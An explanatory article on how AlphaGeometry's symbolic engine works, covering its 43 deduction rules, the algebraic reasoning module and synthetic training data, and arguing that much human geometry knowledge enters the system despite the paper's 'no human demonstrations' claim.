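# Human geometry knowledge in AlphaGeometry's symbolic deduction engine

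## AlphaGeometry and the claim of "no human demonstrations"

AlphaGeometry is a computer program that proves theorems of Euclidean plane geometry, which deals with points, lines and circles. Google DeepMind published it in January 2024. Its main test was IMO-AG-30, a set of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for pre-university students. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, reported that it solved 25 of the 30, while the best earlier method they ran solved ten. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, later reduced the count to 24 because they found that the ninth step of the proof for the first problem of 2020 assumes that three points lie on one line, which no earlier step establishes.

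AlphaGeometry's 2024 result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do in mathematics. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026.

The title of the AlphaGeometry paper makes a claim about how the program gained its ability. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of the program's two parts. A symbolic engine (DD+AR in the paper, DDAR in the code) derives facts from a figure by applying fixed rules and solving equations. A language model, a small neural network with 151 million parameters, suggests new points to add to the figure when the engine gets stuck.

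### The engine's vocabulary

The engine represents everything in a figure through *points*, which are names such as A or B. Two points stand for a line, and two pairs of points stand for the angle between two lines. *Newclid* (Sicca, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which presents a documented rewrite of the AlphaGeometry code, defines the terms that the original paper mostly leaves implicit. A *predicate* is a relation between points that the engine can represent, such as "collinear" or "lie on one circle". A *statement* is a predicate applied to particular points, such as "A, B and C are collinear".

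A *deduction rule* is a geometry theorem, written as premises and a conclusion, that the engine accepts without proof. It has the form P₁(x), …, Pₖ(x) ⇒ Q(x), where the P's and Q are predicates and x stands for points. For example, Newclid's *Rules* includes the rule that if E is the midpoint of AB and F is the midpoint of AC, then EF is parallel to BC. To use a rule, the engine finds points in the figure that satisfy all the premises and then adds the conclusion to its known facts.

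A *full angle* is the angle from one line to another, counted modulo 180 degrees, so 30 degrees and 210 degrees are the same full angle. This convention avoids a lot of case-splitting. Suppose AB is a chord of a circle and P is a third point on the circle. In school geometry, the angle APB has one value when P is on one side of the chord and 180 degrees minus that value when P is on the other, so a careful proof has to treat both cases. The full angle from line PA to line PB is the same in both cases, so a single rule covers them.

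A *construction* is a named action that adds points to a figure, together with the facts it asserts about them. "Take D as the incentre of ABC" adds the centre of the circle inscribed in the triangle and states that the lines from the corners to D bisect the angles there. It also supplies numerical coordinates for D, because the engine keeps a drawn copy of the figure alongside its list of facts. Full angles do not distinguish the inner bisector of an angle from the outer one, so the construction for an excentre (the centre of a circle that touches one side of the triangle from outside) asserts the same kind of facts as the one for the incentre. Only the coordinates distinguish the two points.

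Given a figure, the engine alternates between two procedures. The deductive database (DD) applies the deduction rules until they produce no new facts. Algebraic reasoning (AR) then turns the facts about angles, ratios and distances into linear equations, solves them and passes any new equalities back to DD. When neither procedure adds anything, the engine has reached the *deduction closure*, the set of all facts it can derive from that figure. For a triangle with the midpoints E and F marked, the closure contains "EF is parallel to BC". Reaching the closure usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes on ordinary processors.

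The last basic operation, *traceback*, works backward from a derived fact to the premises and steps it depends on. From "EF is parallel to BC", it leads to the two midpoint facts and excludes all points not involved in them.

### The loop on a small problem

The guide to the released code, Google DeepMind's *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations*, includes a run on a textbook theorem. Given a triangle ABC and a point D such that BD is perpendicular to AC and CD is perpendicular to AB, the task is to prove that AD is perpendicular to BC. In other words, the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point.

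The engine runs first. After two passes it can derive nothing more, and it has not proved the goal. The language model then receives the problem as a line of text and writes candidate *auxiliary constructions*, which are points absent from the problem but needed for the proof. In this run it produces two candidates, the point E where AC meets BD and an intersection of two circles. The model scores E slightly higher, so the engine tries E first and uses it to finish the proof in three passes.

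The language model contributed the point E, which creates two right-angled triangles, ABE and DCE. AC is perpendicular to BD and AB to CD, so the angle at A in the first triangle equals the angle at D in the second. The triangles are therefore similar, and EB:EC = EA:ED. That proportion makes triangles EBC and EAD similar too, and their equal angles give the perpendicular that the problem asks for. The engine produced all nine printed steps, using theorems about similar triangles that people had put into it beforehand.

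On harder problems the loop runs more times and searches much more widely. In the full setting, AlphaGeometry keeps the 512 most promising sequences of constructions and extends them for up to 16 rounds, with 10,000 processors running copies of the engine. The third problem of the 2015 olympiad needed three auxiliary points. Many problems need none, and the engine solves 14 of the 30 without the language model.

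### Making the training data

A language model has to learn from examples which points are worth adding, and there were hardly any examples in geometry. Few human proofs exist in a form that a machine can check, and the specialised geometry languages cannot express many human proofs, such as those that use complex numbers. Trinh and colleagues used the engine to generate examples instead.

A sampler builds random figures by adding one object at a time, choosing uniformly at random among the constructions possible at each step. Adding objects one at a time avoids contradictory premises. The team sampled nearly 1 billion sets of premises. For each set, the engine computes the deduction closure and records which earlier facts each fact came from. Traceback then turns each fact into a theorem with a proof. The fact is the conclusion N, the sampled premises it depends on are the hypotheses P,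 and the steps between them are the proof G(N).

So far this yields only theorems that the engine can prove unaided, with every useful point already in the statement. To produce auxiliary constructions, the procedure relabels the points in P that the proof uses but that are not needed to state the conclusion. The paper's example is again the theorem about altitudes. The engine derives that HA is perpendicular to BC using two other points, D and E, that are not needed to construct either line. The procedure moves D and E from the hypotheses into the proof, so the problem no longer includes them and the solution begins by adding them. Trinh and colleagues call the moved part the dependency difference and present it as the idea that takes the training data beyond what the engine can prove from the problem as stated.

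Some relabelled points are not useful, so the program also discards subsets of the auxiliary points by trial and error and reruns the engine to see whether the conclusion still follows. The process ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced roughly 500 million examples. Removing duplicates left 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million contain at least one auxiliary construction. The longest proof has 247 steps. The language model trained first on all 100 million and then again on the 9 million, because its only task during proof search is to propose auxiliary constructions.

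The team searched the data for its own 30 test problems and found none. It found nearly 20 theorems from the problem collection of JGEX, an older geometry program. The sampler had produced these theorems by chance, without access to the collection. The larger test set, JGEX-AG-231, takes its 231 problems from that collection, so it has a small overlap with the data.

The engine therefore drives both the generation of training data and the search for a proof at test time. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), the paper on the successor program, states this directly. Every deduction in the 100 million proofs is one that the engine could make, so the data could not include a theorem that lies outside its rules and algebra even with extra points. Trinh and colleagues also note that a good strategy for adding points has to suit the particular engine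 that will use them.

### What the paper claims

In this field, a human demonstration is a proof or solution that a person wrote and a program learns from. The abstract describes AlphaGeometry as a prover that "sidesteps the need for human demonstrations by synthesizing millions of theorems and proofs". The conclusion is more specific, stating that the method does without "human-annotated proof examples and human-curated problem statements". Doing without human-curated problems is the more unusual of the two. Earlier language-model provers such as GPT-f learned from human proofs, and later ones generated their own proofs, but only for a fixed list of problems that people had chosen. In the process described above, AlphaGeometry's sampler used neither human proofs nor human problems, so the claim is accurate as a statement about training data.

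In the same paper's introduction, Trinh and colleagues write that they obtained the synthetic theorems "by using existing symbolic engines". DD follows a method that Chou, Gao and Zhang published in 2000, the language for figures resembles that of JGEX, and AR extends a procedure from GeoLogic, another geometry program. Trinh and colleagues claim the combination of DD and AR, with its traceback, as a new contribution, but they do not claim that any of it was learned. When they outline how to apply the method in other fields, they list a symbolic engine among the things a team must supply. According to the guide to the code, the engine "needs definitions and deduction rules to operate", and two text files provide them.

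The phrase "from scratch" also has a narrower meaning in the paper than it may seem to. It describes how the neural network learns to make auxiliary constructions, which earlier programs chose using hand-written templates. The engine still makes the deductions that follow each construction.

Descriptions outside the paper quickly became less precise. In its announcement, DeepMind said it trained AlphaGeometry "from scratch, without any human demonstrations", and did not distinguish between the model and the engine. The Decoder's *Deepmind's AlphaGeometry solves complex math and is a crucial step toward AGI* went further and described a system that learns geometry "without relying on human demonstration or instruction". The claim about instruction is hard to defend, because a file of theorems that a program must accept is instruction in any ordinary sense.

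On the day the paper appeared, mathematicians and programmers discussed it in a chat thread that Floris van Doorn opened, *AlphaGeometry* (2024). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote there that, as he understood it, the synthetic problems came from "some basic axioms". His main point, that the training data contained no internet text, is right. But "basic axioms" understates the engine's built-in knowledge, because the paper says that provers of this family use higher-level rules than the minimal axioms of Hilbert or Tarski. Another participant, Junyan Xu, accepted that the model had seen no olympiad problems but suspected that existing ones might have guided the researchers in designing the generator. A search for duplicate problems could not detect such influence.

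### Where human knowledge can still enter

Knowledge that people had before the first random figure was drawn can reach AlphaGeometry by five routes.

1. The written deduction rules are theorems that people selected and phrased. A missing rule can put a theorem out of reach, and a powerful one can shorten a proof to a line.
2. The algebra rests on a human choice of representation. Someone had to see that equalities of angles and ratios become linear equations once each line has a direction and each length a logarithm.
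3. The program code makes some inferences that are in neither text file. Sicca and colleagues call them *intrinsic rules*. One example is the step from "these lines are perpendicular" to "the angle between them is 90 degrees". The code also consults the drawn figure for some conditions that the engine does not prove.
4. The constructions determine which random figures the sampler can produce. An action such as "take the incentre" already contains a piece of geometry that people thought worth naming.
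5. The test problems passed through human hands. In van Doorn's thread Trieu Trinh, the paper's first author, wrote that he had collected the 30 problems and translated them manually into the engine's language. This work cannot have taught the model anything, but it does affect what a score of 25 out of 30 measures.

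## Listing the deduction rules and tracing their origin

The written rules are the easiest of these five routes to inspect. They are all in one text file of the released code, `rules.txt`, usually with one theorem per line. The file contains 43 rules, numbered r00 to r42, and Sicca and colleagues call it the most explicitly written piece of the engine.

### How to read a rule

In the file, a rule's premises stand to the left of an arrow and its conclusion to the right. Rule r13 has two premises. The first, `cong O A O B`, means the segments OA and OB have the same length, and the second, `ncoll O A B`, means O, A and B do not lie on one line. The conclusion uses `eqangle`, a predicate that takes eight points, two for each of four lines. Here it means the full angle from OA to AB equals the full angle from AB to OB. The whole rule is the school theorem that an isosceles triangle has equal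 base angles. The letters are placeholders for any points in the figure.

Trinh and colleagues call a rule of this form a definite Horn clause, a term from logic. The rule applies only when every premise holds, and it has exactly one conclusion. It cannot express "or" or "there is a point such that", so it can relate points already in the figure but cannot add new ones. AlphaGeometry has a language model because new points must come from outside the rules.

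*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* lists nine basic predicates for the original AlphaGeometry: equal lengths, equal angles, equal ratios, perpendicular lines, parallel lines, collinear points, points on one circle, and an angle or a ratio with a given constant value. The rules also use a few others, such as "midpoint", "centre of the circle" and "similar triangles".

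The engine's limited set of predicates sometimes forces an odd wording. Rule r17 is the theorem that the angle at the centre of a circle is twice the angle at the circumference. According to Newclid's documentation, the engine has a predicate for the midpoint of a segment but none for the bisector of an angle. So r17 takes O as the centre of the circle through A, B and C, takes M as the midpoint of BC, and concludes that ∠(AB, AC) = ∠(OB, OM). Because OM bisects the central angle BOC, the rule can express the theorem without a factor of two.

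### Why matching is slow

To apply a rule, the program has to find points that fit it. Rule r13 needs three points for O, A and B, and there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose them from a figure with ten points. Rule r34, on similar triangles, needs two triangles, which may share corners, so there are 720² = 518,400 ways to choose them from ten points and about 47 million from twenty. Most of these choices fail immediately, but a program that can't narrow the search still has to check each one.

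The first AlphaGeometry engine more or less went down the list of rules and tried each one on all combinations of points. The AlphaGeometry2 team gives the worst case for finding candidate similar triangles as on the order of N⁸ for a figure of N points, so doubling the number of points can multiply the work by 256. The engine then had to check each candidate's premises against the known facts, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of clauses.

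An equal-angle fact can be written in 128 ways, because each of its four lines can be named with its two points in either order, and the four lines can be arranged in eight ways that express the same equation. Older implementations of the method converted each fact to a standard text form. AlphaGeometry stores its facts in a graph whose structure handles reorderings like these.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GenesisGeo*, rebuilt the AlphaGeometry pipeline on top of Newclid's engine and found that matching still took the most time. The engine saves the results of its first pass for reuse, but that pass took so long that it determined the total running time. They changed the engine to measure all angles and ratios in the drawn figure, consider only those that agree numerically, and abandon a rule as soon as one premise fails. These changes, together with a partial rewrite in the faster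 language C++, made the engine run 120 times faster. Some of that gain came from the rewrite, so the speedup is only a rough guide to how much time matching had been taking.

### What the 43 rules contain

The rules fall into five families. Some rules could fit in more than one family, so classifying them takes judgement (r29, on midpoints, could also count as bookkeeping), but these choices do not change the overall picture.

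| Family | Rules | Number | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles and inscribed angles | r01, r03–r05, r15–r21, r24 | 12 | Equal angles on the same arc, tangents, the right angle in a semicircle |
| Similar and congruent triangles | r32–r40 | 9 | The school criteria, such as two equal angles or three equal sides |
| Thales and midpoints | r06, r07, r25–r27, r29, r41, r42 | 8 | Parallel lines cutting other lines in proportion, diagonals of a parallelogram |
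| Bisectors and isosceles triangles | r11–r14, r22, r23 | 6 | Angle bisectors, perpendicular bisectors, equal base angles |
| Bookkeeping | r00, r02, r08–r10, r28, r30, r31 | 8 | Two lines perpendicular to a third are parallel, cancelling a common ratio |

Along with r13, these five rules give a fair idea of how advanced the rules are. Their wording follows Newclid's documentation, which lists r03 and r34 among the rules whose original statements it changed.

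- r03: If A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, then ∠(PA, PB) = ∠(QA, QB).
- r04: If ∠(PA, PB) = ∠(QA, QB) and A, B, P and Q are not collinear, then the four points lie on a circle.
- r12: If ∠(AB, AD) = ∠(AD, AC), D lies on the line BC, and A, B and C are not collinear, then DB/DC = AB/AC.
- r34: If triangles ABC and PQR have equal angles at B and Q and at C and R, and their corners run in the same direction, then the triangles are similar.
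- r42: If AB, CD and MN are parallel, M lies on AD, N lies on BC, and A, B and C are not collinear, then MA/MD = NB/NC.

Under rule r12, the bisector theorem, an angle bisector of a triangle divides the opposite side in the ratio of the two adjacent sides. Full angles allow one line of the file to cover both the inner and outer bisectors, which most textbooks treat separately.

Rules r03 and r04 state the two directions of the same theorem. The engine applies rules only from left to right, so a theorem that holds in both directions needs two lines. Ten such pairs take up 20 of the 43 lines, so the list has fewer distinct theorems than rules.

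### Theorems, not axioms

None of the rules quoted above is an axiom in the usual sense. An axiom system for geometry starts from as little as possible. The logician Alfred Tarski's system, like the engine, has only points as objects, but it has just two basic relations: one point lies between two others, and two pairs of points are equally far apart. Angles, circles and parallel lines are defined later, and every fact about them needs a proof.

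Those proofs depend on many earlier definitions and results. GeoCoq is a library of machine-checked geometry, and *IsaGeoCoq* (Coghetto, 2026) ports part of it to another proof assistant. GeoCoq starts from Tarski's axioms and reaches midpoints in chapter 7, angles in chapter 11 and parallel lines in chapter 12. AlphaGeometry assumes rule r06, which says that the line through the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side, but in GeoCoq the rule cannot be stated until parallel lines are defined in chapter 12.

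Euclid proves some of the rules as theorems, including r13 as the fifth proposition of his first book, r03 as proposition 21 of the third and r12 as proposition 3 of the sixth. A few rules are close to axioms. David Hilbert's system, published in 1899, has an axiom very close to r33, the criterion that two sides and the angle between them determine a triangle. Hilbert and Tarski also need axioms which guarantee that certain points exist, and a Horn clause cannot express those. The engine gets its points from the constructions instead.

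Sicca and colleagues also describe the engine as working from a collection of theorems rather than purely from axioms. But Trinh and colleagues observe that AlphaGeometry proves things with a much lower-level toolkit than people do, and the rules in the file are consistent with this. They cover roughly what a good school course does, though they are stated with unusual care. A trained olympiad contestant knows dozens of named results, such as Simson's line or Pappus's theorem, and neither of these is among the 43 rules.

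### Why a redundant rule is still worth having

Some of the rules follow from others. For example, r06 follows from r27, a more general theorem about proportional segments. If E and F are the midpoints of AB and AC, then AE/EB and AF/FC both equal 1, so EF is parallel to BC by r27. A minimal list would therefore omit r06, but it is worth keeping in a search with a time limit because it has only two premises to match, compared with five for r27, and reaches the conclusion in one step.

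Mathematically, r03 follows from r17. Let A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, draw its centre O, and let M be the midpoint of AB. By r17, ∠(PA, PB) and ∠(QA, QB) both equal ∠(OA, OM), so they equal each other, as r03 states.

This argument uses two points, O and M, that the statement of r03 does not mention. If the figure lacks them, the engine cannot carry out the argument, because no rule can add a point. Without r03, the language model would have to propose a centre and a midpoint whenever a proof needed two angles on the same arc, and the engine would have to run again after each proposal. The usual proof of r12 also needs an extra point, where the line through C parallel to AD meets the extension of BA.

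So a rule like r03 or r12 stores the result of an auxiliary construction that somebody made long ago, without the extra points. The language model only has to add the points that these human-written rules have not already made unnecessary.

Each extra rule slows the engine, which has to match it on every pass. According to Newclid's documentation, its developers tried different combinations of rules and abandoned some, typically for efficiency. A rule list is thus a compromise between how much the engine can prove and how fast it runs, and developers settle it by experiment.

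### The isosceles triangle in the paper's opening figure

The paper's introductory example shows how much the engine depends on its list of rules. The opening figure illustrates the loop between engine and language model with a proof that a triangle ABC in which AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. According to the caption, the engine fails to find a proof, so the language model adds "D as the midpoint of BC". Two deductions then finish the proof. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles at B and C are equal. Because D lies on BC, these are also the angles at B and C in the original triangle.

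But the goal is r13 with different letters. Replacing O with A, A with B and B with C turns the rule into "if AB = AC and the three points are not collinear, then ∠(AB, BC) = ∠(BC, AC)". With the released file, the engine should prove this in one step on its first pass, without a midpoint or a language model. A later edit to the rules does not explain the mismatch, because Newclid's documentation lists r13 among the rules of the original AlphaGeometry work, and Newclid did not change r13's wording.

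The theorem can also enter through the construction used to state a problem. In the original code, the construction for an isosceles triangle includes the equal angles as well as the equal sides. Sicca and colleagues added a variant that includes only the equal sides and leaves the engine to prove that the angles are equal. Stating the example with the original construction would have given the engine its conclusion as a premise.

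The figure therefore illustrates the loop and cannot be the record of a run with the released rules. The theorem was probably chosen because every reader knows it and can follow the proof at a glance. The figure does not affect the 25 solved problems.

The figure misleads about where the knowledge comes from. It shows the engine starting without Euclid's fifth proposition, and a network trained on synthetic proofs adding the midpoint the engine needs to prove it. In the released program, people supplied the theorem as rule r13. If the training data generator used the released rules, the network could hardly have learned to add this midpoint from its data either. The conclusion follows from r13 alone, so the generator's check for useless auxiliary points would have removed the midpoint.

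The altitude problem that comes with the released code is a better example. No rule from r00 to r42 states that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in a point, so the engine cannot solve the problem without the extra point E. Newclid later added the altitude theorem as r43, which reduces the proof to one step. Whether a proof needs an auxiliary point therefore depends on both the theorem and the rule list.

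### Where the rules came from

Programs of this family go back to 1959, when Herbert Gelernter at IBM published a machine that proved school-level theorems. It worked backward from the goal, looking for facts that would imply it, and used a drawn figure to reject any that were false in the drawing. Such programs wrote proofs that people could read, but *Towards a geometry deductive database prover* (Baeta and Quaresma, 2023) describes the approach as too narrow and inefficient to progress much beyond its early success. For decades the stronger provers were algebraic ones, which turn a figure into polynomial equations and give no readable proof.

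The deductive database of Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang, published in 2000, reversed the direction and worked forward from the figure, regardless of the goal. Their program keeps a list of new facts. It takes one fact at a time, applies every rule that can use it, and adds the results to the list. When the list is empty, the program has found the closure. It can also restart with extra points, whose number stays finite because no new point can depend on an earlier new one.

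Gao built this into Geometry Expert (GEX), a program for drawing figures and exploring their properties. According to *Building Dynamic Mathematical Models with Geometry Expert*, the database for a diagram contains every property that follows from "a fixed set of geometric rules or axioms", and the program can produce a proof of each one. He designed GEX for teaching as much as for research. Java Geometry Expert (JGEX) is the later version.

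Chou and his colleagues also wrote down 18 heuristics for adding points. When OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, one of these heuristics, as Trinh and colleagues quote it, extends the line AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA. DeepMind kept the form of the rules, the forward search and much of the vocabulary, but left these heuristics out of AlphaGeometry and used them only in a comparison system.

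Baeta and Quaresma tried to build a prover from the list of rules in the 2000 paper and found errors in the list. One rule gives "collinear" four points where the predicate takes three, and another uses an equality of segments that the paper never defines. They also found that JGEX, from the same group, uses a different set of rules. The published rules are not enough to prove the first example in JGEX's collection for this method. They lack the rule that if F is equally far from D and E, and G is the midpoint of DE, then FG is perpendicular to DE. Once Baeta and Quaresma added this rule, their prover solved the problem.

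The engine's answer depends on the list of deduction rules as well as on the theorem's premises. Baeta and Quaresma note that how many conjectures such a prover can settle depends on the set of rules that someone chose. This is hard to reconcile with the AlphaGeometry paper, in which Trinh and colleagues write that DD and AR depend only on a theorem's premises and therefore "do not require any design choices in their implementation". Once the rules are in place, though, the engine has nothing to tune, and it always gives the same answer for the same figure.

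### How many rules are there?

Works differ on the number of deduction rules, mostly because they count different lists. In the AlphaGeometry paper, Trinh and colleagues credit 75 rules to Chou and his colleagues. Readers can easily mistake this for AlphaGeometry's own total, because the paper gives no separate count for its engine and refers them to the 2000 publication for the full list. AlphaGeometry's released file lists 43 rules.

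In *A Look into AlphaGeometry*, a bachelor's thesis from Bologna, Crisostomo (2025) gives "about 70" rules for the older program and 43 for the new one, and attributes the drop to the graph in which AlphaGeometry stores its facts. The graph explains at least part of the drop. For example, the first rule in the 2000 list turns "A, B and C are collinear" into "A, C and B are collinear". AlphaGeometry's graph does this automatically, so the rule is unnecessary. Trinh and colleagues confirm that the graph absorbed some of the old rules, and that the program writes them out again when it prints a proof. They do not say how many, so the graph may not account for all 32 missing lines. Some of the geometry has moved from the rule file into the code, so the shorter file does not mean that the engine contains less of it.

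Higher totals come from Newclid, which kept the original rule numbers and added to them. Sicca and colleagues refer to rules r1 to r69, but the numbering starts at r00, which makes 70. The documentation for version 3.0 goes up to r92, though not all of these labels belong to rules in use. Newclid still runs 31 of the original 43 rules. It replaced five rules on congruent and similar triangles with stricter versions, and it dropped seven of the eight bookkeeping rules because algebraic reasoning already covers them.

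## Working through the algebraic reasoning module

AR covers those seven bookkeeping rules because each reduces to simple arithmetic once angles and ratios are written as linear equations. A linear equation only adds and subtracts multiples of its unknowns, and a computer can solve hundreds of them together in a moment. Adding AR raises the number of IMO-AG-30 problems the engine solves without the language model from seven to 14, and none of the knowledge behind that gain is in the rule file.

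### Turning facts into equations

AR represents the direction of each line as an unknown. The direction of AB, written d(AB), is the angle between the horizontal axis and the line, modulo π (180 degrees). The full angle from one line to another is the difference of their directions. "AB is parallel to CD" becomes d(AB) = d(CD), and "AB is perpendicular to CD" becomes d(CD) = d(AB) + π/2. The order of perpendicular lines doesn't matter, because π/2 and −π/2 are the same modulo π. If A, E and B lie on one line, then d(AE), d(EB) and d(AB) are the same unknown.

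A ratio equation such as AB/CD = EF/GH is not linear in the lengths, so Trinh and colleagues take the logarithm of each length as the unknown. Logarithms turn division into subtraction, and the proportion becomes the linear equation log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

Logarithms don't help when a proof adds lengths, so AR has another set of unknowns that give the position of each point along each line through it. A length is then the difference between two positions. Suppose A, B, C and D lie in that order on a line, at positions a, b, c and d, and AB = CD. Then b − a = d − c, which rearranges to c − a = d − b, so AC = BD.

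An equality of two angles, two ratios or two distances has the form a − b = c − d. AR stores it as a row of numbers, with +1, −1, −1 and +1 in the columns of its four unknowns and 0 everywhere else. Constants have their own columns. AR enters one half in the "pi" column for a right angle and uses the "1" column for a fixed ratio such as 5:12.

### Solving the equations

Gaussian elimination removes unknowns from a set of equations by adding multiples of one equation to another. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e. The first two rearrange to a + c = 2b and a + c = 2d, so b = d. Elimination also gives a = 1.5d − 0.5e and c = 0.5d + 0.5e.

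AR then looks for equalities that fit one of the three patterns the engine's predicates can express: x₁ = x₂, x₁ − x₂ = x₂ − x₃, or x₁ − x₂ = x₃ − x₄. In the example, b = d is a new fact for the deductive database, while a = 1.5d − 0.5e fits no pattern and stays in the matrix.

Testing the last pattern on 50 unknowns means checking about 5.5 million ordered choices of four. Duan and colleagues, who wrote their own version of AR, instead compute each of the 2,450 differences xᵢ − xⱼ once and look for repeats. They then halve the work by using sums, because x₁ − x₂ = x₃ − x₄ is equivalent to x₁ + x₄ = x₂ + x₃ and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

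The step from 2b = 2d to b = d is valid for lengths, but not for angles modulo 180 degrees. If b is 10 degrees and d is 100, then 2b and 2d are 20 and 200 degrees, which are equal modulo 180, but lines at angles b and d are perpendicular. Trinh and colleagues describe one elimination procedure for all kinds of unknown. They write that environments of this type verify each proof step numerically. Such a check would reject the wrong case, but it would rely on the drawing, because the algebra alone doesn't determine whether b = d.

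### The altitudes of a triangle

The theorem about altitudes shows how AR and the written rules depend on each other. The guide to the released code uses the same theorem, with different letters and a different proof. In triangle ABC, let D on AC and E on AB be the feet of the altitudes from B and C, and let H be the point where BD meets CE. The goal is to show that AH is perpendicular to BC.

The constructions supply two equations, d(BD) − d(AC) = π/2 and d(CE) − d(AB) = π/2. From there the proof takes four steps.

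1. AR finds that the full angle from DA to DH equals the one from EA to EH, since both are right angles. It finds the same for the angles from DB to DC and from EB to EC.
2. Rule r04 turns each pair of equal angles into a circle. One circle passes through A, H, D and E, and the other through B, C, D and E.
3. Rule r03 turns each circle into new equal angles. On the first circle, the angles at A and D over the chord EH are equal, so d(AH) − d(AB) = d(BD) − d(DE). On the second, the angles at D and C over the chord EB are equal, so d(BD) − d(DE) = d(CB) − d(CE).
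4. AR combines these two equations with the right angle between CE and AB.

The last step looks like this in the matrix:

| | d(AH) | d(AB) | d(CB) | d(BD) | d(CE) | d(DE) | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: first circle | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Row 2: second circle | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 3: CE ⊥ AB | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −½ |
| Row 1 + row 2 − row 3 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +½ |

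The bottom row means d(AH) − d(CB) + π/2 = 0. Modulo π, that is the equation for "AH is perpendicular to BC".

The proof needs the points D and E. Without them, AR has equations for the directions of AB, AC, BH and CH, but d(AH) appears in none of them, so its column contains only zeros and elimination cannot determine it. D and E make the two circles possible, and one of those circles yields an equation that contains d(AH).

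The engine also has to identify which rows produced the result, because traceback needs the premises of every step. Elimination loses this information by mixing the rows together, so Trinh and colleagues recover it with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Let A be the matrix of known equations and b the row of coefficients of the result. For each row i, the program chooses xᵢ, the number of times to add the row, and yᵢ, the number of times to subtract it. It minimises the total Σ(xᵢ + yᵢ), subject to Aᵀ(x − y) = b. In the example, the solution adds rows 1 and 2 once each and subtracts row 3 once, for a total of three. The matrix also contains a row for BD ⊥ AC, for which both numbers are zero. That fact is still a premise of the whole proof, because the circles depend on it.

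A small set of premises matters for the training data because an unnecessary premise can bring in an unnecessary point, which the language model would then learn to add. The program comes close to finding the fewest premises, but it minimises the number of uses, so one row used twice counts the same as two rows used once. It also can't work exactly as the paper describes. In the paper's example, b = d comes from half of the first equation plus half of the second, and no whole-number combination gives it unless the target is doubled to 2b = 2d. Sicca and colleagues, who worked from the code, mention only linear programming, which allows fractions.

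### What people decided in advance

People chose which predicates AR turns into equations. According to Sicca and colleagues, the original code had no separate list of these predicates, and they wrote one while reorganising it. The original engine converts parallel lines, perpendicular lines, equal angles, equal ratios and equal lengths, and has partly working support for constants. It does not convert the predicate for points on one circle, so AR cannot use a circle until r03 has turned it into equal angles.

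The boundary can be arbitrary, as the treatment of midpoints shows. The original engine could use rule r29 to derive that two midpoints divide their segments in the same ratio. But when Sicca and colleagues tested the engine on small problems, they found that it had no connection between "M is the midpoint of AB" and the ratio 1:2. They added that connection as rule r51. According to Newclid's documentation, the rule's only purpose is to let AR use midpoints.

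AR keeps the logarithms of lengths separate from positions, so it can multiply ratios and add distances, but not both in one equation. Newclid's rule r71 fills one of the gaps this leaves, the step from AB/AC = DE/DF to AB/BC = DE/EF when A, B and C lie on one line and D, E and F on another. A person would subtract lengths to get BC and EF, which requires knowing the order of the points on each line. The rule takes that order from the drawn figure. According to the documentation, AR alone cannot derive the result.

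### GeoLogic and Todd's angle theorems

AR's Gaussian elimination comes from *GeoLogic* (Olšák, 2020), a program in which a person proves theorems by applying tools to a drawing. GeoLogic's core holds systems of equations for angles and ratios, and it computes an angle as one line's direction minus another's, just as AR does. AlphaGeometry added distances and constants such as π. Trinh and colleagues also cite Philip Todd's work as a similar process for angles alone.

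Olšák's main example is Simson's line. If X lies on the circle through A, B and C, then the feet of the perpendiculars from X to the three sides lie on one line. The user tells the program which points lie on common circles and applies the inscribed-angle theorem to each circle. The core then completes the chain of equal angles by itself. In AlphaGeometry, the deductive database does the user's steps, using r04 to find the circles and r03 to apply the theorem.

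*A Method for the Automated Discovery of Angle Theorems* (Todd, 2022) describes a method from Geometry Expressions, a commercial geometry program, that also gives each line a direction and each hypothesis a row. For example, if line k bisects the angle between lines i and j, then 2d(k) − d(i) − d(j) = 0. A statement about angles follows from the hypotheses if its row is a combination of their rows. But Todd counts angles modulo 2π, so an angle and its supplement differ. This makes the theorems less general, which he accepts because it matches how students and engineers think of angles. Like the AlphaGeometry engine, his program keeps a numerical sketch of the figure to resolve what the equations leave ambiguous, which here is how many multiples of 2π to add.

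### Is linear algebra geometry knowledge?

The table lists the seven rules that AR makes redundant. In it, ∠(AB, CD) is the full angle from AB to CD.

| Rule | Theorem | What AR does |
|---|---|---|
| r00 | If AB ⊥ CD and CD ⊥ EF, then AB ∥ EF | Adds π/2 twice, which makes π, or 0 |
| r02 | If ∠(AB, PQ) = ∠(CD, PQ), then AB ∥ CD | Cancels d(PQ) |
| r08 | If AB ⊥ CD and EF ⊥ GH, then ∠(AB, EF) = ∠(CD, GH) | Subtracts one right angle from the other |
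| r09 | If ∠(AB, CD) = ∠(MN, PQ) and ∠(CD, EF) = ∠(PQ, RU), then ∠(AB, EF) = ∠(MN, RU) | Adds the two equations |
| r10 | If AB/CD = MN/PQ and CD/EF = PQ/RU, then AB/EF = MN/RU | Adds the two equations, in logarithms |
| r30 | If ∠(AB, PQ) = ∠(CD, UV) and PQ ⊥ UV, then AB ⊥ CD | Substitutes one equation into the other |
| r31 | If AB/PQ = CD/UV and PQ = UV, then AB = CD | Cancels log PQ and log UV |

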